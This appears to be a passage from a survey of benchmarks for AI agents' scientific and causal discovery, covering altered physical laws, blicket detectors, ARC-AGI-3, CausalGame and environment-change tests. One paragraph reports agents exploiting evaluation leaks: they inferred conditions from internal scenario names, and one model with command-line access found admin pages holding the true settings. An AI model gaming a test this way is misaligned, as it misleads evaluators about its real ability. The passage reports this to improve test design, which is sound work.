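Yu and colleagues also built a harness that records each hypothesis, the evidence for and against it, and the questions still open. It raised the three overall scores to 53.0%, 60.9% and 72.1%, but none of the models found more than 18% of the hard laws in complex systems. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the scores don't show how well the strongest would do. Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse than the older Flash-Lite model on NewtonBench but better on two other discovery tests, so a NewtonBench score is a poor measure of general scientific ability.

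The scores are also sensitive to details of the setup. Measurement noise of only 0.0001 cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 13 to 15%. Letting the agents run code tripled GPT-4.1's score to 16.1%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 48.3% to 37.6%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the stronger models used code to refine an early guess instead of considering other equations.

A fair criticism of this approach is that it gives the agent too much help. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticizes physics tests for this when they shift the parameters of well-known laws and list the relevant variables, which leaves little conceptual work to do. Its own worlds are hand-picked and have unusual force laws, and the agent has to infer each law from the noisy paths of test particles. In Yu and colleagues' runs with the basic harness, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 6.1% of these worlds at the first attempt and the other two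 models passed none. The noise and the moving particles also make the task harder, so the unusual laws don't fully explain the low pass rates.

Another option is to alter obscure laws. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 118 problems from the research literature, added new terms to the published formula for each, and built simulators that match the original data. An agent gets half marks for the published formula and full marks for the complete altered one. GPT-6 averaged 72%, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 58 to 59%. Eight of the other eleven models averaged between 46% and 53%, which is about what an agent would get by submitting the published formula every time, though we can't tell from the averages alone whether they did this.

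A test can also let the agent explore the altered world. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, built LongChang, a set of simulated rooms with balls and boxes. In each of 14 rooms, one physical law is different. In one room, for example, two balls rise when they are close together. Nobody tells the agent that anything is unusual or what to look for. GPT-6 Astra identified the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and eleven other models never did. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about each room, its success rate rose only to 28.6%, so noticing the anomaly was not the main obstacle.

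LongChang also has a fifteenth room where physics is normal. The judge rejected 36% of the reports on this room because they either claimed an altered law or explained normal physics without adequate evidence. Every test with altered laws should include a control like this, because otherwise an agent that always reports something strange will look more perceptive than it is.

### Old habits or poor learning?

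An agent can fail on an altered law because it can't learn the new law or because it keeps assuming the old one. A single score on altered laws doesn't distinguish these causes, but an evaluator can separate them by presenting the same laws again with neutral labels. If force now falls with distance to the power 1.5, an agent that sees the names "mass" and "distance" will expect the usual power of 2. Renaming the variables x1, x2 and x3 gives the agent the same numbers without suggesting gravity.

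Suppose an agent finds the law this often (the numbers are invented):

| | Meaningful names | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|
| Original law | 90% | 60% |
| Altered law | 35% | 55% |

The agent scores 55 points lower on the altered law than on the original when the names are meaningful, but only 5 points lower when they are neutral. Meaningful names raise its score by 30 points under the original law and lower it by 20 under the altered one, so this agent learns new laws reasonably well but relies too much on familiar names. If it had scored 35% on the altered law with both kinds of names, the problem would have been learning the new law.

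Existing tests cover parts of this design. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) covers the top row. It turns 97 physics problems into interactive experiments and can withhold first the description of the situation, then the meanings of the variables, and finally their names. The equations are still those of real physics.

*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) covers the left-hand column. It pairs each of 44 scientific relations, 20 of them classical laws, with an altered version that has the same inputs and outputs. Nine models, each given four observations chosen in advance, found the exact classical law in 18 to 67% of runs, depending on the model, but never found the exact altered law. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that familiar knowledge gets in the way.

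Another of their results suggests a different explanation, at least for the strongest models. In an easier version of the task, the agent receives a formula that contains both the original law and the altered one, and only has to work out which applies. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 95% of runs with either law. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98% on the original laws and 97% on the altered ones, and GPT-6 Astra scored 82% and 88%. These models readily identified an altered law when they were given it, but they couldn't construct it from four observations, partly because the alterations make the law more complicated by adding terms and interactions.

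Weaker models did much worse on the altered laws, as they would if they relied on habit. Qwen3.7 Plus scored 82% on the original laws and 38% on the altered ones, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 90% and 40%. In 2023, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 often used the familiar rule even after they had told it the new one. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the best models now seem much less prone to this.

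Neutral labels don't remove all of an agent's habits. An agent may prefer whole-number exponents whatever the variables are called, which will count against it when a law has an exponent of 1.5. Agents also hold on to ideas that didn't come from textbooks. Yu and colleagues analysed NewtonBench runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and found that in 15.7% of them, the model kept a belief after recognising evidence against it. However, their categories don't distinguish a textbook law from the model's own first guess.

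### Worlds made of objects, space and motion

A designer can avoid familiar laws altogether. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a collection of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and must work out what its few controls do and what counts as winning. The games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have insides and symmetries, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers avoid numbers, letters, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go".

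This method suits comparisons between people and machines because neither can look up the rules, but it is the most expensive. The foundation set up its own game studio, where thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. It tested 414 candidate games on human players, and the finished collection has 135. The foundation keeps 110 of these private because a designer would have to spend time replacing any that leaked, whereas a generator could replace a leaked system in seconds.

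Core knowledge also gives people an advantage over language models, because people have handled objects since infancy and the models have mostly read about them. A game's code defines its rules completely but doesn't list the variables or the causal arrows between them, so an evaluator who wants to compare the agent's causal graph with the true one has to write the true one first.

### What the labels give away

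Surface details can reveal to an agent what kind of system it is in. In the earlier ARC tests, each puzzle is a grid of integers that stand for colours. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on them, the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt contained neither the colour scheme nor the name of the test. The model recognised the test from its format alone. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, though not that the model remembered any particular solution.

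Variable names, units, file names and error messages can leak information in the same way. The order of the columns in a data file can too, if the generator always writes causes before effects.

The simplest way to check whether an agent already knows a system is to make it answer without any data. On *SciGame*'s classical laws, GPT-6 Astra's predictions scored 0.64 out of 1 before it had made any observations. On relations from papers published between April and September 2026, they scored 0.32. Huang and colleagues gave models only the descriptions of the inputs and outputs, and asked for the published formula five times. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three answers matched it. Of the 118 formulas, 11 were recalled by all fourteen models and 46 by none. An evaluator can use such results to decide which laws are obscure enough for a test.

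A run without data can miss cues that help only in combination with experiments, so the evaluator should also shuffle the names, colour codes and column order, change the file format, and run the agent again on the same mechanism. An agent that relies on its experiments should do about as well as before. If the agent does worse, the old labels were probably helping.

Testers need to reshuffle the labels for every run, because an agent can learn a fixed substitution. The labels should also be easy to read, since long random strings are hard to keep track of and that difficulty alone might explain a drop in the score. Trying several sets of short, neutral labels helps rule this out.

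### Checks before any agent plays

**The agent must be able to gather enough evidence to identify the true law.** Suppose force is inversely proportional to distance to the power 1.5, but the agent can only try distances between 1 and 1.1 metres. An inverse-square law with a suitable constant then fits to within about 2.4% across that range, and modest noise will hide the difference. If the agent can try distances from 1 to 4 metres, every inverse-square law is wrong by at least a third somewhere in the range.

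Zhao and colleagues checked their pairs by scoring each true law on data from its counterpart, and every law failed. This shows that the data are enough to distinguish the two laws, but not that an agent could find the right one from scratch with four observations. A better check is to write a program that has only the agent's information and controls, and confirm that it finds the answer within the budget. When every agent scores zero, as on *SciGame*'s altered classical laws, this check should come first. Scores also depend on the standard of success. On altered relations from recent papers, GPT-6 Astra predicted accurately in 65% of cases after eight observations, but *SciGame*'s stricter standard also requires the exact equation.

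**People should be able to solve the system if the results will compare them with agents.** Ten members of the public tried each candidate game for *ARC-AGI-3*, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans. Some people did solve each one, but that doesn't mean a typical person can. A game that only one person in ten could solve would still have a 26% chance of passing with ten testers, and the designers could revise a rejected game and try again. Many of the games, though, were solved by six or more people.

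The foundation accepts a level only if a player who presses buttons at random wins at most once in 10,000 tries. Each game's opening level is exempt because it serves as a tutorial. In one public game, random play wins the opening level once in 355 tries.

To estimate such figures, the foundation's software maps the states that a player can reach and the actions that connect them. The chance of winning from a state is then the average of the chances from the states that its available actions lead to:

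$$P(s) = \frac{1}{|A(s)|} \sum_{a \in A(s)} P(s_a)$$

Here A(s) is the set of actions available in state s, and s_a is the state that action a leads to. P is 1 for a completed level and 0 for a lost one. If every press must be the right one of five buttons, a five-press level is too easy, since a player would complete it by chance 1 time in 3,125, while a six-press level passes, at 1 in 15,625.

The random player's win rate depends on how many moves it gets, since with unlimited moves it would eventually win many levels. If its chance of winning is 1 in 10,000 per attempt, an agent that can restart a thousand times has almost a 10% chance of winning by luck. A smarter search does better than random play. The two best entries in a 2025 preview contest relied on trying as many different actions as possible, so it makes sense to run a simple search program as well as a random player. In a law-discovery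 task, a program that fits a generic curve to the data can serve as the baseline.

**Two environments should not share a solution.** Otherwise, an agent can learn the trick in one and repeat it in the other, and twenty environments may amount to only a few separate tests. *ARC-AGI-3*'s designers checked this by comparing the lengths of programs. Take one program that solves game A, another that solves game B, and a third that solves both. The games are probably too similar if the third program is at least 50% shorter than the first two joined together:

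$$L(AB) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,[L(A) + L(B)]$$

Whatever two games have in common needs to be written only once. If games A and B each need 500 lines separately, and 500 lines are also enough for both together, the designers would reject the pair.

The threshold is very lenient, however. A program that solves both games can't be shorter than the shortest program for the harder one. So if all the programs are as short as possible, the saving can reach 50% only when the games need equally long programs and one program of that length solves both. Suppose game A needs 200 lines, game B needs 800, and 820 lines solve both. The pair passes because the saving is only 18%, even though nearly everything in A is already in B. Real programs are rarely as short as possible, so the test can catch some other pairs, but it mainly catches near-duplicates. Dividing the saving by the length of the shorter program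 would make the test more sensitive. In this example, the result would be 180 lines out of 200, or 90%.

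## Deciding what the agent may observe and change

Before running any agent, the evaluator should work out which causal models the permitted experiments can tell apart, and how many experiments that takes. Even a perfect agent has to guess if its permitted observations and experiments reveal too little. But an agent that is permitted too much can try everything without having to decide what is worth trying.

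### How many experiments a causal graph needs

Three variables allow 25 causal graphs without loops. An agent that can only observe can learn which variables vary together, and whether two of them still do among cases where the third has the same value. This is enough to sort the 25 graphs into 11 groups, but not to tell apart the graphs within a group. Suppose X and Z vary together overall, but not among cases with the same Y. Then X may affect Z through Y, Z may affect X through Y, or Y may cause both. If there is an arrow between every pair, six graphs fit the data, and the agent can't learn the direction of any arrow by observing.

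The agent can infer causal direction from observation alone if X and Z are unrelated overall but related among cases with the same Y, because X and Z must then both be causes of Y. Otherwise, it needs interventions or a correct assumption about the form of the equations.

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) calculates how many experiments are needed to determine the whole causal graph. In each experiment, the experimenter randomizes one or more variables over many cases and records the rest. Randomizing only X shows whether X affects Y. If it doesn't, Y might still affect X, because randomizing X prevents other variables from affecting it. The experimenter then needs another experiment that randomizes only Y or neither variable, since randomizing both reveals nothing about whether one affects the other.

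With N > 2 variables, N − 1 experiments are enough if each randomizes a single variable, and in the worst case that many are necessary. If an experiment can randomize any number of variables at once, log₂ N + 1 experiments (rounded down) are enough.

With eight variables, for example, the experimenter can number them from 000 to 111 in binary. One experiment randomizes every variable whose first digit is 1, another those whose second digit is 1, and another those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in some digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomizes exactly one member. Variable 111 gets randomized every time, which hides its causes, so the experimenter also needs a round of plain observation. That makes four experiments instead of seven. The savings grow quickly:

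| Variables | One at a time | Up to four at a time | Any number at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 7 | 5 |
| 64 | 63 | 31 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 511 | 11 |

These figures assume perfect data, no feedback and no hidden common causes. If two variables may share a hidden cause, as the two lamps shared a switch, observing them no longer shows whether there is an arrow between them, and the experimenter may have to randomize each one separately. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N single-variable experiments are then always enough, or 2 log₂ N if each experiment can randomize several variables.

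An evaluator who forbids the agent to change a variable should check which arrows this leaves undecided, because an agent should not lose marks for missing an arrow that no permitted experiment could have revealed.

### The blicket detector

The best-known small example is the blicket detector from developmental psychology, a box that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The learner puts objects on the box, watches the light, and then says which objects are blickets. A single blicket is enough to light the box under the disjunctive ("any one") rule, while the conjunctive ("all") rule requires every blicket to be on it at once.

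The learner already knows that the objects affect the box and not the other way round. As GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, the causal graph is also the same under both rules, with an arrow from each blicket to the box. The learner has to discover the mechanism as well as the graph, so the counts above don't apply. The relevant count is the number of yes-or-no tests the learner needs.

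Four objects allow 16 possible sets of blickets, and two rules make 32 combinations. Some of these behave identically, however. If there is only one blicket, the rules agree, which removes four combinations. If there are no blickets, the box stays dark under either rule, which removes one more. That leaves 27 distinguishable hypotheses. For N objects, the number is

$$2^{N+1} - N - 1$$

Four yes-or-no tests can produce only 16 different sets of results, so the learner needs at least five. Testing each object separately works under the "any one" rule, but if the "all" rule holds and there are at least two blickets, the box stays dark every time and 12 hypotheses remain.

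A better plan starts with A and B together. Of the 27 hypotheses, 13 predict that the box will light up and 14 that it won't, so either result removes about half. The plan then continues as follows:

| Results so far | Remaining tests |
|---|---|
| AB lit | A, B, C and D separately |
| AB dark, ACD lit, CD lit | C, then D |
| AB dark, ACD lit, CD dark | AC, then AD |
| AB dark, ACD dark, BCD lit | BC, then BD |
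| AB dark, ACD dark, BCD dark | ABC, then ABD, then ABCD if both are dark |

Suppose C and D are the blickets and both are needed to light the box. The box stays dark for AB, lights up for ACD and CD, then stays dark for C alone and D alone. These five tests identify both the blickets and the rule. Under the "any one" rule, C and D would each have lit the box alone.

The plan takes a sixth test only when there are no blickets or all four objects are needed. These two cases give different results only when all four objects are on the box, and no other plan can guarantee an answer in five tests. The instructions can reduce the number of tests an agent needs. If they say that there is at least one blicket, five tests are always enough. If they say that there are exactly two, only 12 hypotheses remain and four tests are enough.

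### Enough tests, but not too many

The minimum number of tests is the lower limit for the budget, and the number of possible experiments is the upper limit, since an agent that can run them all doesn't need to choose among them. With four objects, the limits are close together, at six tests and 15 combinations. With eight objects, there are 503 hypotheses, which require at least nine tests, and 255 combinations, so the budget can allow several wasted tests and still be too small to try every combination.

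GX-Chen and colleagues used both problem sizes and allowed 32 steps each time. In each step, the agent moved one object on or off the box and saw whether the light was on. An agent can visit all 16 arrangements of four objects in 15 moves, so 32 steps was generous for the smaller problem but limiting for the larger one.

The agent needs a larger budget of trials when its observations are noisy. If the light is wrong 10% of the time and the agent repeats each test three times and takes the majority result, each conclusion is wrong 2.8% of the time. Over five tests, the chance of at least one mistake is about 13%. Repeating each test five times reduces that chance to about 4%, but takes 25 trials instead of 15.

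A strict limit also hides how an agent decides that it has enough evidence. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), language models alternate between guessing and testing for a fixed 45 turns. This makes it easy to measure confirmation bias by counting how often a model chooses a test that doesn't fit its current guess, but the model doesn't decide when to stop. To measure that decision, it is better to set a generous cap, let the agent stop early, and record its accuracy and the number of tests it used.

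### Children, students and early AI agents

Until 2022, in most blicket studies of the two rules, the experimenter chose the evidence people saw. Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, let 85 children aged four and five experiment freely on a virtual detector with three objects, two of which were blickets. Some children had first seen one detector that clearly followed the "any one" rule and another that clearly followed the "all" rule, while the others had seen an ambiguous demonstration.

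The children lit the box within 12 to 24 seconds on average, depending on the group, but kept experimenting for about three minutes. Those who had seen both rules tried about 5.4 of the seven possible combinations, compared with about 3.8 for the others. The children identified the blickets better than chance but made mistakes. They also repeated combinations, often with the objects in a different order. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the children may have been considering hypotheses the researchers had left out. Repeating a combination in a new order is a useful test for a child who wonders whether order matters, even if it looks wasteful to someone counting only 12 or 27 hypotheses.

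A companion paper, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), gave language models written versions of the demonstrations and asked which of the two earlier detectors a new one resembled. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), which summarizes this work, GPT-3 and PaLM couldn't infer the causal structure from observations. Agents trained by reinforcement learning or imitation learned the structures in their training set but failed on others.

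Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Visual Reasoning under Uncertainty*, built a larger version called IVRE. It has nine objects, of which one to four are blickets. The agent sees four random combinations and then has up to ten steps in which to propose experiments and state its beliefs. These are the percentages of episodes that each player solved when the machines received a symbolic description of the scene:

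| Player | Solved |
|---|---|
| 54 university participants | 98% |
| Program that tracks every possibility and tests the most uncertain object | 84% |
| Best agent trained by reinforcement learning | 46% |
| Program that tests objects one at a time but reasons only about the latest | 44% |
| Program that tracks every possibility but tests at random | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11% |

The three programs show that good reasoning and good experiments are both necessary. The best program's 84% is surprisingly low, since ten steps should be enough to test every uncertain object separately. Its failures presumably come from implementation details. When the learning agents had to work from images, they solved less than 1% of episodes.

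IVRE has a more serious weakness as a test of causal learning. It always uses the "any one" rule, so testing objects separately always works, and an agent that can't consider any other rule has an advantage over one that can.

### The bias towards "any one"

GX-Chen and colleagues used both rules and found this bias. They turned the detector into a text game with two blickets among four or eight objects, and tested models including GPT-4o, DeepSeek's chat and reasoning models, and Google's Gemma 3. After exploring, the agent had to say whether each object was a blicket. The models generally did worse under the "all" rule, and worse still with eight objects. A program that always chose the most informative next move found the answer every time under both rules, so the "all" rule isn't inherently harder here.

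Part of the problem was poor exploration. Some models occasionally eliminated hypotheses more slowly than an agent that moved objects at random. The models also had trouble with inference. The researchers gave every model the record of the ideal program's experiments, which left only one possible answer. The models improved, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score under the "all" rule. GPT-4o still did worse with that rule than with the other.

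Adults have a similar bias. In earlier experiments, four-year-olds who had seen evidence for the "all" rule applied it to new objects, while adults tended to stick with the "any one" rule. Most of the language models answered like the adults. GX-Chen and colleagues speculate that the models absorbed the bias from text written by adults, but their experiments don't test this.

Their remedy is to make the model write down alternatives before it experiments. The model proposes hypotheses, and the procedure discards duplicates and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then chooses actions to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, crosses off those that the results contradict, and repeats. With enough distinct hypotheses at the start, the gap between the rules disappeared in the eight-object game. This is good evidence that the models could do the reasoning but didn't consider enough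 possibilities. It is less clear how well the method would work in systems where plausible hypotheses are harder to list.

Several of the same researchers tested newer models in 2026. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults and language models four objects, two of which lit the box, and let them test as much as they wanted. A success required the right objects and the right rule:

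| Player | "Any one" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

Most of the models still had the bias, but GPT-5 had almost none and did better than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues write that models lag behind the "top" human explorers under the "all" rule, but no model could have beaten that group because it includes only people who got everything right. In successful attempts under the "all" rule, GPT-5 used 10.4 tests on average and the adults used 11.2, both roughly twice the minimum.

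The 24 trials for each rule were four repetitions of six arrangements, so small differences between models mean little. GPT-5 is also well behind the best models of late 2026. Challenging current models with a blicket detector will probably require more objects, a tighter budget or a less familiar rule.

### When the observations mislead

In a blicket detector, the agent sees everything that matters and the light is reliable. Real evidence often lacks both properties. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 14 scenarios built around three common problems: hidden confounders, selection bias (the way cases enter the data distorts the relationships in it) and measurement error (recorded values differ from the true ones).

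The agent designs drones by deciding how much armour to give each component. It can send out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches and sees which survive. It then submits one final design and a report explaining it. The final design flies 1,000 times, and in most scenarios the agent wins if at least 75% of the final drones survive.

In the "antenna trap", storms occur on 80% of flights and can destroy the antenna. A working antenna emits signals that help the enemy detect the drone, and detected drones often get shot down. It is therefore best to leave the antenna unprotected. The simulator calculates the antenna's remaining health H from its armour a and the storm damage d:

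$$H = \max(0,\; 50 - d + \min(3.5a,\; 0.8d))$$

If the antenna works, the chance of detection is b + 0.75 × H/50, where b is a baseline. If the antenna is dead, the chance is only 0.3b. Taking a storm damage of 60 and a baseline of 10% as an example:

| Antenna armour | Remaining health | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 21% |
| 10 | 25 | 48% |
| 20 | 38 | 67% |

In most versions, the agent starts with an archive of past flights that includes only the drones that survived. The archive can't show whether armouring the antenna helped, because it omits the drones that were lost. The armour still looks useful, because many of the surviving drones had well-armoured antennas.

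Chen and colleagues describe two real sessions. One agent distrusted the archive and flew the default design again as a control. Every drone in the archive had survived, but only 40% survived in the new batch. The agent then removed the antenna armour, and survival rose to 85%. Its final design also had no antenna armour, and 92.6% of those drones survived. The other agent played a harder variant and never tried antenna armour below 20. It submitted the design from its best batch, which had armour of 40 and a 60% survival rate, but only 34.4% of the final drones survived.

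The budget partly explains this mistake. Ten equal batches contain 20 drones each, and a design with a true survival rate of 50% will reach 60% or more in about a quarter of such batches. The design that scores best across several batches is therefore likely to look better than it is. The budget is large enough to detect an effect like the jump from 40% to 85%, but one batch can't reliably distinguish a design that just misses the 75% threshold from the best design.

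Across all scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate of the 30 models, at 68.0%. Choosing armour at random gives 52%, and Chen and colleagues calculate that the best possible designs achieve 78 to 85%. They conclude that no model shows reliable causal thinking. Their website has a different ranking of 29 models, led by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 70.9%. Selection bias made the task harder, since agents averaged 63.8% with it and 72.5% without it.

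Claude Opus 4.5's scores varied widely between scenarios. It averaged 79% on the six antenna scenarios, above the winning threshold, and 70% on six others in which a hidden mission zone determines both the drone's altitude and the electromagnetic interference that actually brings drones down. CausalGame's *Documentation* compares this setup to a historical error about cholera, in which altitude seemed to protect people but the real cause was contaminated water at low elevations. Scores of 31% and 27% on two scenarios where conditions change before the final flights lowered the model's overall average.

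Those two scenarios may be unfair. In one, storms occur on 70% of flights during exploration but only 30% in the final test, which reverses the best choice of antenna armour. As with the lever and the gate, the agent needs to know the new weather, which it can't learn from experiments in the old weather. Scores can also exceed the calculated optimum. It is about 82% for the antenna family, yet Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6% on one antenna variant.

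The written reports are stronger evidence for the pessimistic conclusion. Three language models graded them, and 87 to 92% of sessions scored zero on each causal-reasoning criterion. The agents' designs also suggest that they did not experiment systematically. In 74% of antenna sessions, the agent tried at most two values for at least one component, and in about 10%, it found a suitably low value for the antenna armour but then submitted a high one. However, the 30 did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

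CausalGame also let agents see information that its designers hadn't meant to reveal. In early runs, the interface showed the scenario's internal name, and one agent correctly inferred from "env_shift" in the name that conditions would change. Depending on the model, agents repeated the internal name in their reports in 20 to 62% of trials, and in those trials the leak raised survival by 18.5 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had access to a command line, also found administrative pages that contained the true settings. The designers removed these leaks before collecting their main results. Evaluators should check what an agent can reach through its tools as well as what the instructions offer.

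### Must the agent run the experiments itself?

The results of an experiment contain the same information whoever chose the experiment, so an evaluator can supply the evidence when testing only whether an agent can infer causes from good evidence. To test whether the agent can find out how a new system works, the evaluator has to let it choose the experiments too.

People seem to learn more from their own experiments. Samiei and colleagues had some adults run experiments and paired each of them with another adult who only watched the same tests and results. Under the "all" rule, 69% of the experimenters identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the observers. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% of them identified the right objects. This last figure is hard to interpret because results that didn't match their own proposals may simply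 have confused them.

Language models do not consistently do better when they choose their own experiments. The models that GX-Chen and colleagues tested did better with experiments chosen by the ideal program than with those chosen by GPT-4o, and in *CausaLab*, GPT-5.2 predicted better from old records alone than when it could also experiment. To locate an agent's weakness, an evaluator can run it once with its own experiments and once with a record of ideal ones. If the agent succeeds only with the ideal record, it needs to get better at designing experiments.

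Lampinen, Chan and colleagues argued in 2023, in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, that an agent can learn how to experiment from passive training, such as the text prediction that makes up most of a language model's training. They trained agents to imitate an expert that first experimented on a system and then used the results to pursue a goal. When these agents were allowed to intervene, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Language models could also do this when the prompt included a few examples of experimentation with explanations and reasoning.

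This is possible because an agent that has learned to change each variable, see what happens and then use whatever worked can apply the same procedure to a system with different causes. But passive training supplies only the procedure, so the agent must still be able to intervene in the new system. The training data must also contain examples of good experiments, and in Lampinen and colleagues' more complex environment, the agents needed explanations in words as well.

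The procedure may also be wrong for the new system. An agent that has watched experts solve only "any one" detectors could reasonably learn to test objects separately, but under the "all" rule the box would then never light up. An evaluator should include systems where the experts' usual procedure fails, to find out whether the agent has learned to design experiments or only to copy a procedure.

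## Changing the environment between learning and testing

Once the agent has finished experimenting, the evaluator changes part of the environment and scores how the agent responds. A useful change makes the agent's old habits fail but leaves some of what it learned about causes valid.

### Changes that break a habit

Suppose a valve adds a litre of water per second to a tank with a gauge. A float opens the door when the tank holds ten litres, and the attempt fails if the tank overflows at twelve. The tank always starts empty in the learning phase, so the habit of opening the valve for ten seconds works. It still works if the evaluator repaints the walls, but it makes the tank overflow if the tank starts with four litres. An agent that knows how the parts work would open the valve for six seconds instead.

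Before running any agent, the evaluator can check a change by listing strategies that succeed before the change and trying each one after it. The change is worth using if those strategies fail but a player that knows the true mechanism succeeds.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, automated this for language-model agents that work at a computer's command line. Their software, AGNI, extracts the assumptions behind a successful run, such as where a tool is or how it behaves. It then changes the environment so that one assumption no longer holds, keeps the goal the same, and checks that the task is still solvable. The agents did substantially worse on the altered tasks. They often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause. Basing the change on a particular run makes it relevant to that agent's plan, but the same change may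 not affect another agent's plan, so it's hard to compare agents this way.

### Six kinds of change

Each kind of change rules out some strategies and leaves others available:

| Change | In the tank room | Simpler strategy that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| New starting values | The tank starts with four litres | Leave the valve open until the door opens |
| New appearance, same mechanism | The valve is green instead of red, and on another wall | Ignore colours and turn anything that turns |
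| New goal | Fill the tank to exactly five litres | Close the valve when the gauge reaches five |
| One mechanism altered | The valve adds only half a litre per second | Try longer and longer times until one works |
| Known mechanisms combined | Ice blocks the pipe, and the agent has learned elsewhere that a heater melts ice | Carry out the two old routines one after the other |
| Same abstract structure, every part replaced | A crank charges a battery, and the full battery releases a hatch | Learn the new room quickly from scratch |

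The evaluator can often block the simpler strategy with a small change to the task. If the agent has to choose the number of seconds in advance, before the valve opens, it can't just watch the door or the gauge. When the mechanism has been altered, the evaluator must then tell the agent the new flow rate or give it a chance to measure it.

To make a combination of mechanisms informative, the evaluator should let them interact. Suppose the melted ice adds three litres to the tank. An agent that runs the heater and then opens the valve for ten seconds causes a flood, while one that understands both mechanisms opens it for only seven seconds.

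Mechanisms can also change in kind. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) changes hidden rules while the agent is working, either by replacing the factor that matters or by reversing the direction of an effect. In the tank room, a pump might fill the tank instead of the valve, or the valve might drain it. A reversal is especially revealing because an agent that keeps its old habit makes things worse. The language-model agents tested were poor at exploring and at adapting to the new rules.

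When every part is new, an agent can carry over only the abstract pattern that something builds up unseen until it releases something else. Knowing this pattern should help the agent keep turning a crank when nothing seems to happen. Invented parts with neutral labels make a better test than familiar ones like cranks and batteries.

### CausalWorld: changing one physical variable at a time

In *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020), a simulated robot with three fingers builds shapes out of blocks. The evaluator can set gravity, friction, and the mass, size, colour and position of each block, separately or together. Each variable has two ranges, A and B. For example, blocks weigh 15 to 45 grams in range A and 45 to 100 grams in range B. If an agent trains entirely in range A and its score drops when only the mass comes from range B, the evaluator knows that the change in mass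 caused the drop.

The researchers defined twelve test protocols, each specifying the variables to change and their ranges. The score is the fraction of the goal shape that the blocks fill. The researchers trained 180 agents, using three reinforcement learning algorithms, four tasks, three training regimes and five random seeds.

On the pushing task, agents that had always trained on the same setup could handle new starting positions for the block but not new goal positions. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that these agents could handle new starting positions because they had already pushed the block to many different positions while learning. Agents that had trained with varied goals could also handle new goals. Those that trained with every variable changing at once learned nothing useful, even after 100 million steps. None of the algorithms learned to stack two blocks.

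The agents therefore coped mainly with changes in whatever had varied during training, as we would expect if they had learned habits. Even a robot that handled heavier blocks may not represent mass, because it might just push hard every time.

*CausalWorld* has influenced the study of transfer less than its design deserved. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used the twelve protocols to evaluate an agent that learns causal representations. But *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024) reports finding no earlier work that used the benchmark mainly to study transfer and the order of training tasks.

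### WorldTest and AutumnBench

An agent that explores while pursuing a reward may learn only what the reward requires. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore propose WorldTest, a protocol in which the agent first explores without any reward or goal. The agent can reset the environment at any time, and it decides when to move on to the test.

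The evaluator then puts the agent in a derived challenge environment, a modified version of the original with an explicit objective:

$$\tau(\mathcal{M}, \xi) = (\mathcal{M}', R, H)$$

Here M is the original environment, τ is the type of test, ξ is the set of randomly drawn details, M′ is the challenge environment, R is the scoring rule, and H is the number of steps. In the tank room, τ might be "start with some water in the tank" and ξ might be four litres. M′ is then the room with four litres in the tank, R gives one point for opening the door without a flood, and H might be the number of steps in twenty seconds.

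Before it explores, the agent knows the type of test but not the details. Its score depends only on what it does in the challenge environment, so people and programs can take the same test without having to draw a causal graph.

AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and sandcastles and a version of the game Nim. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results. Each world comes with three tasks, which makes 129 in total:

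- **Masked-frame prediction.** The agent steps through a recording in which part of the grid is eventually hidden, and chooses from six options for what is behind the mask at the end.
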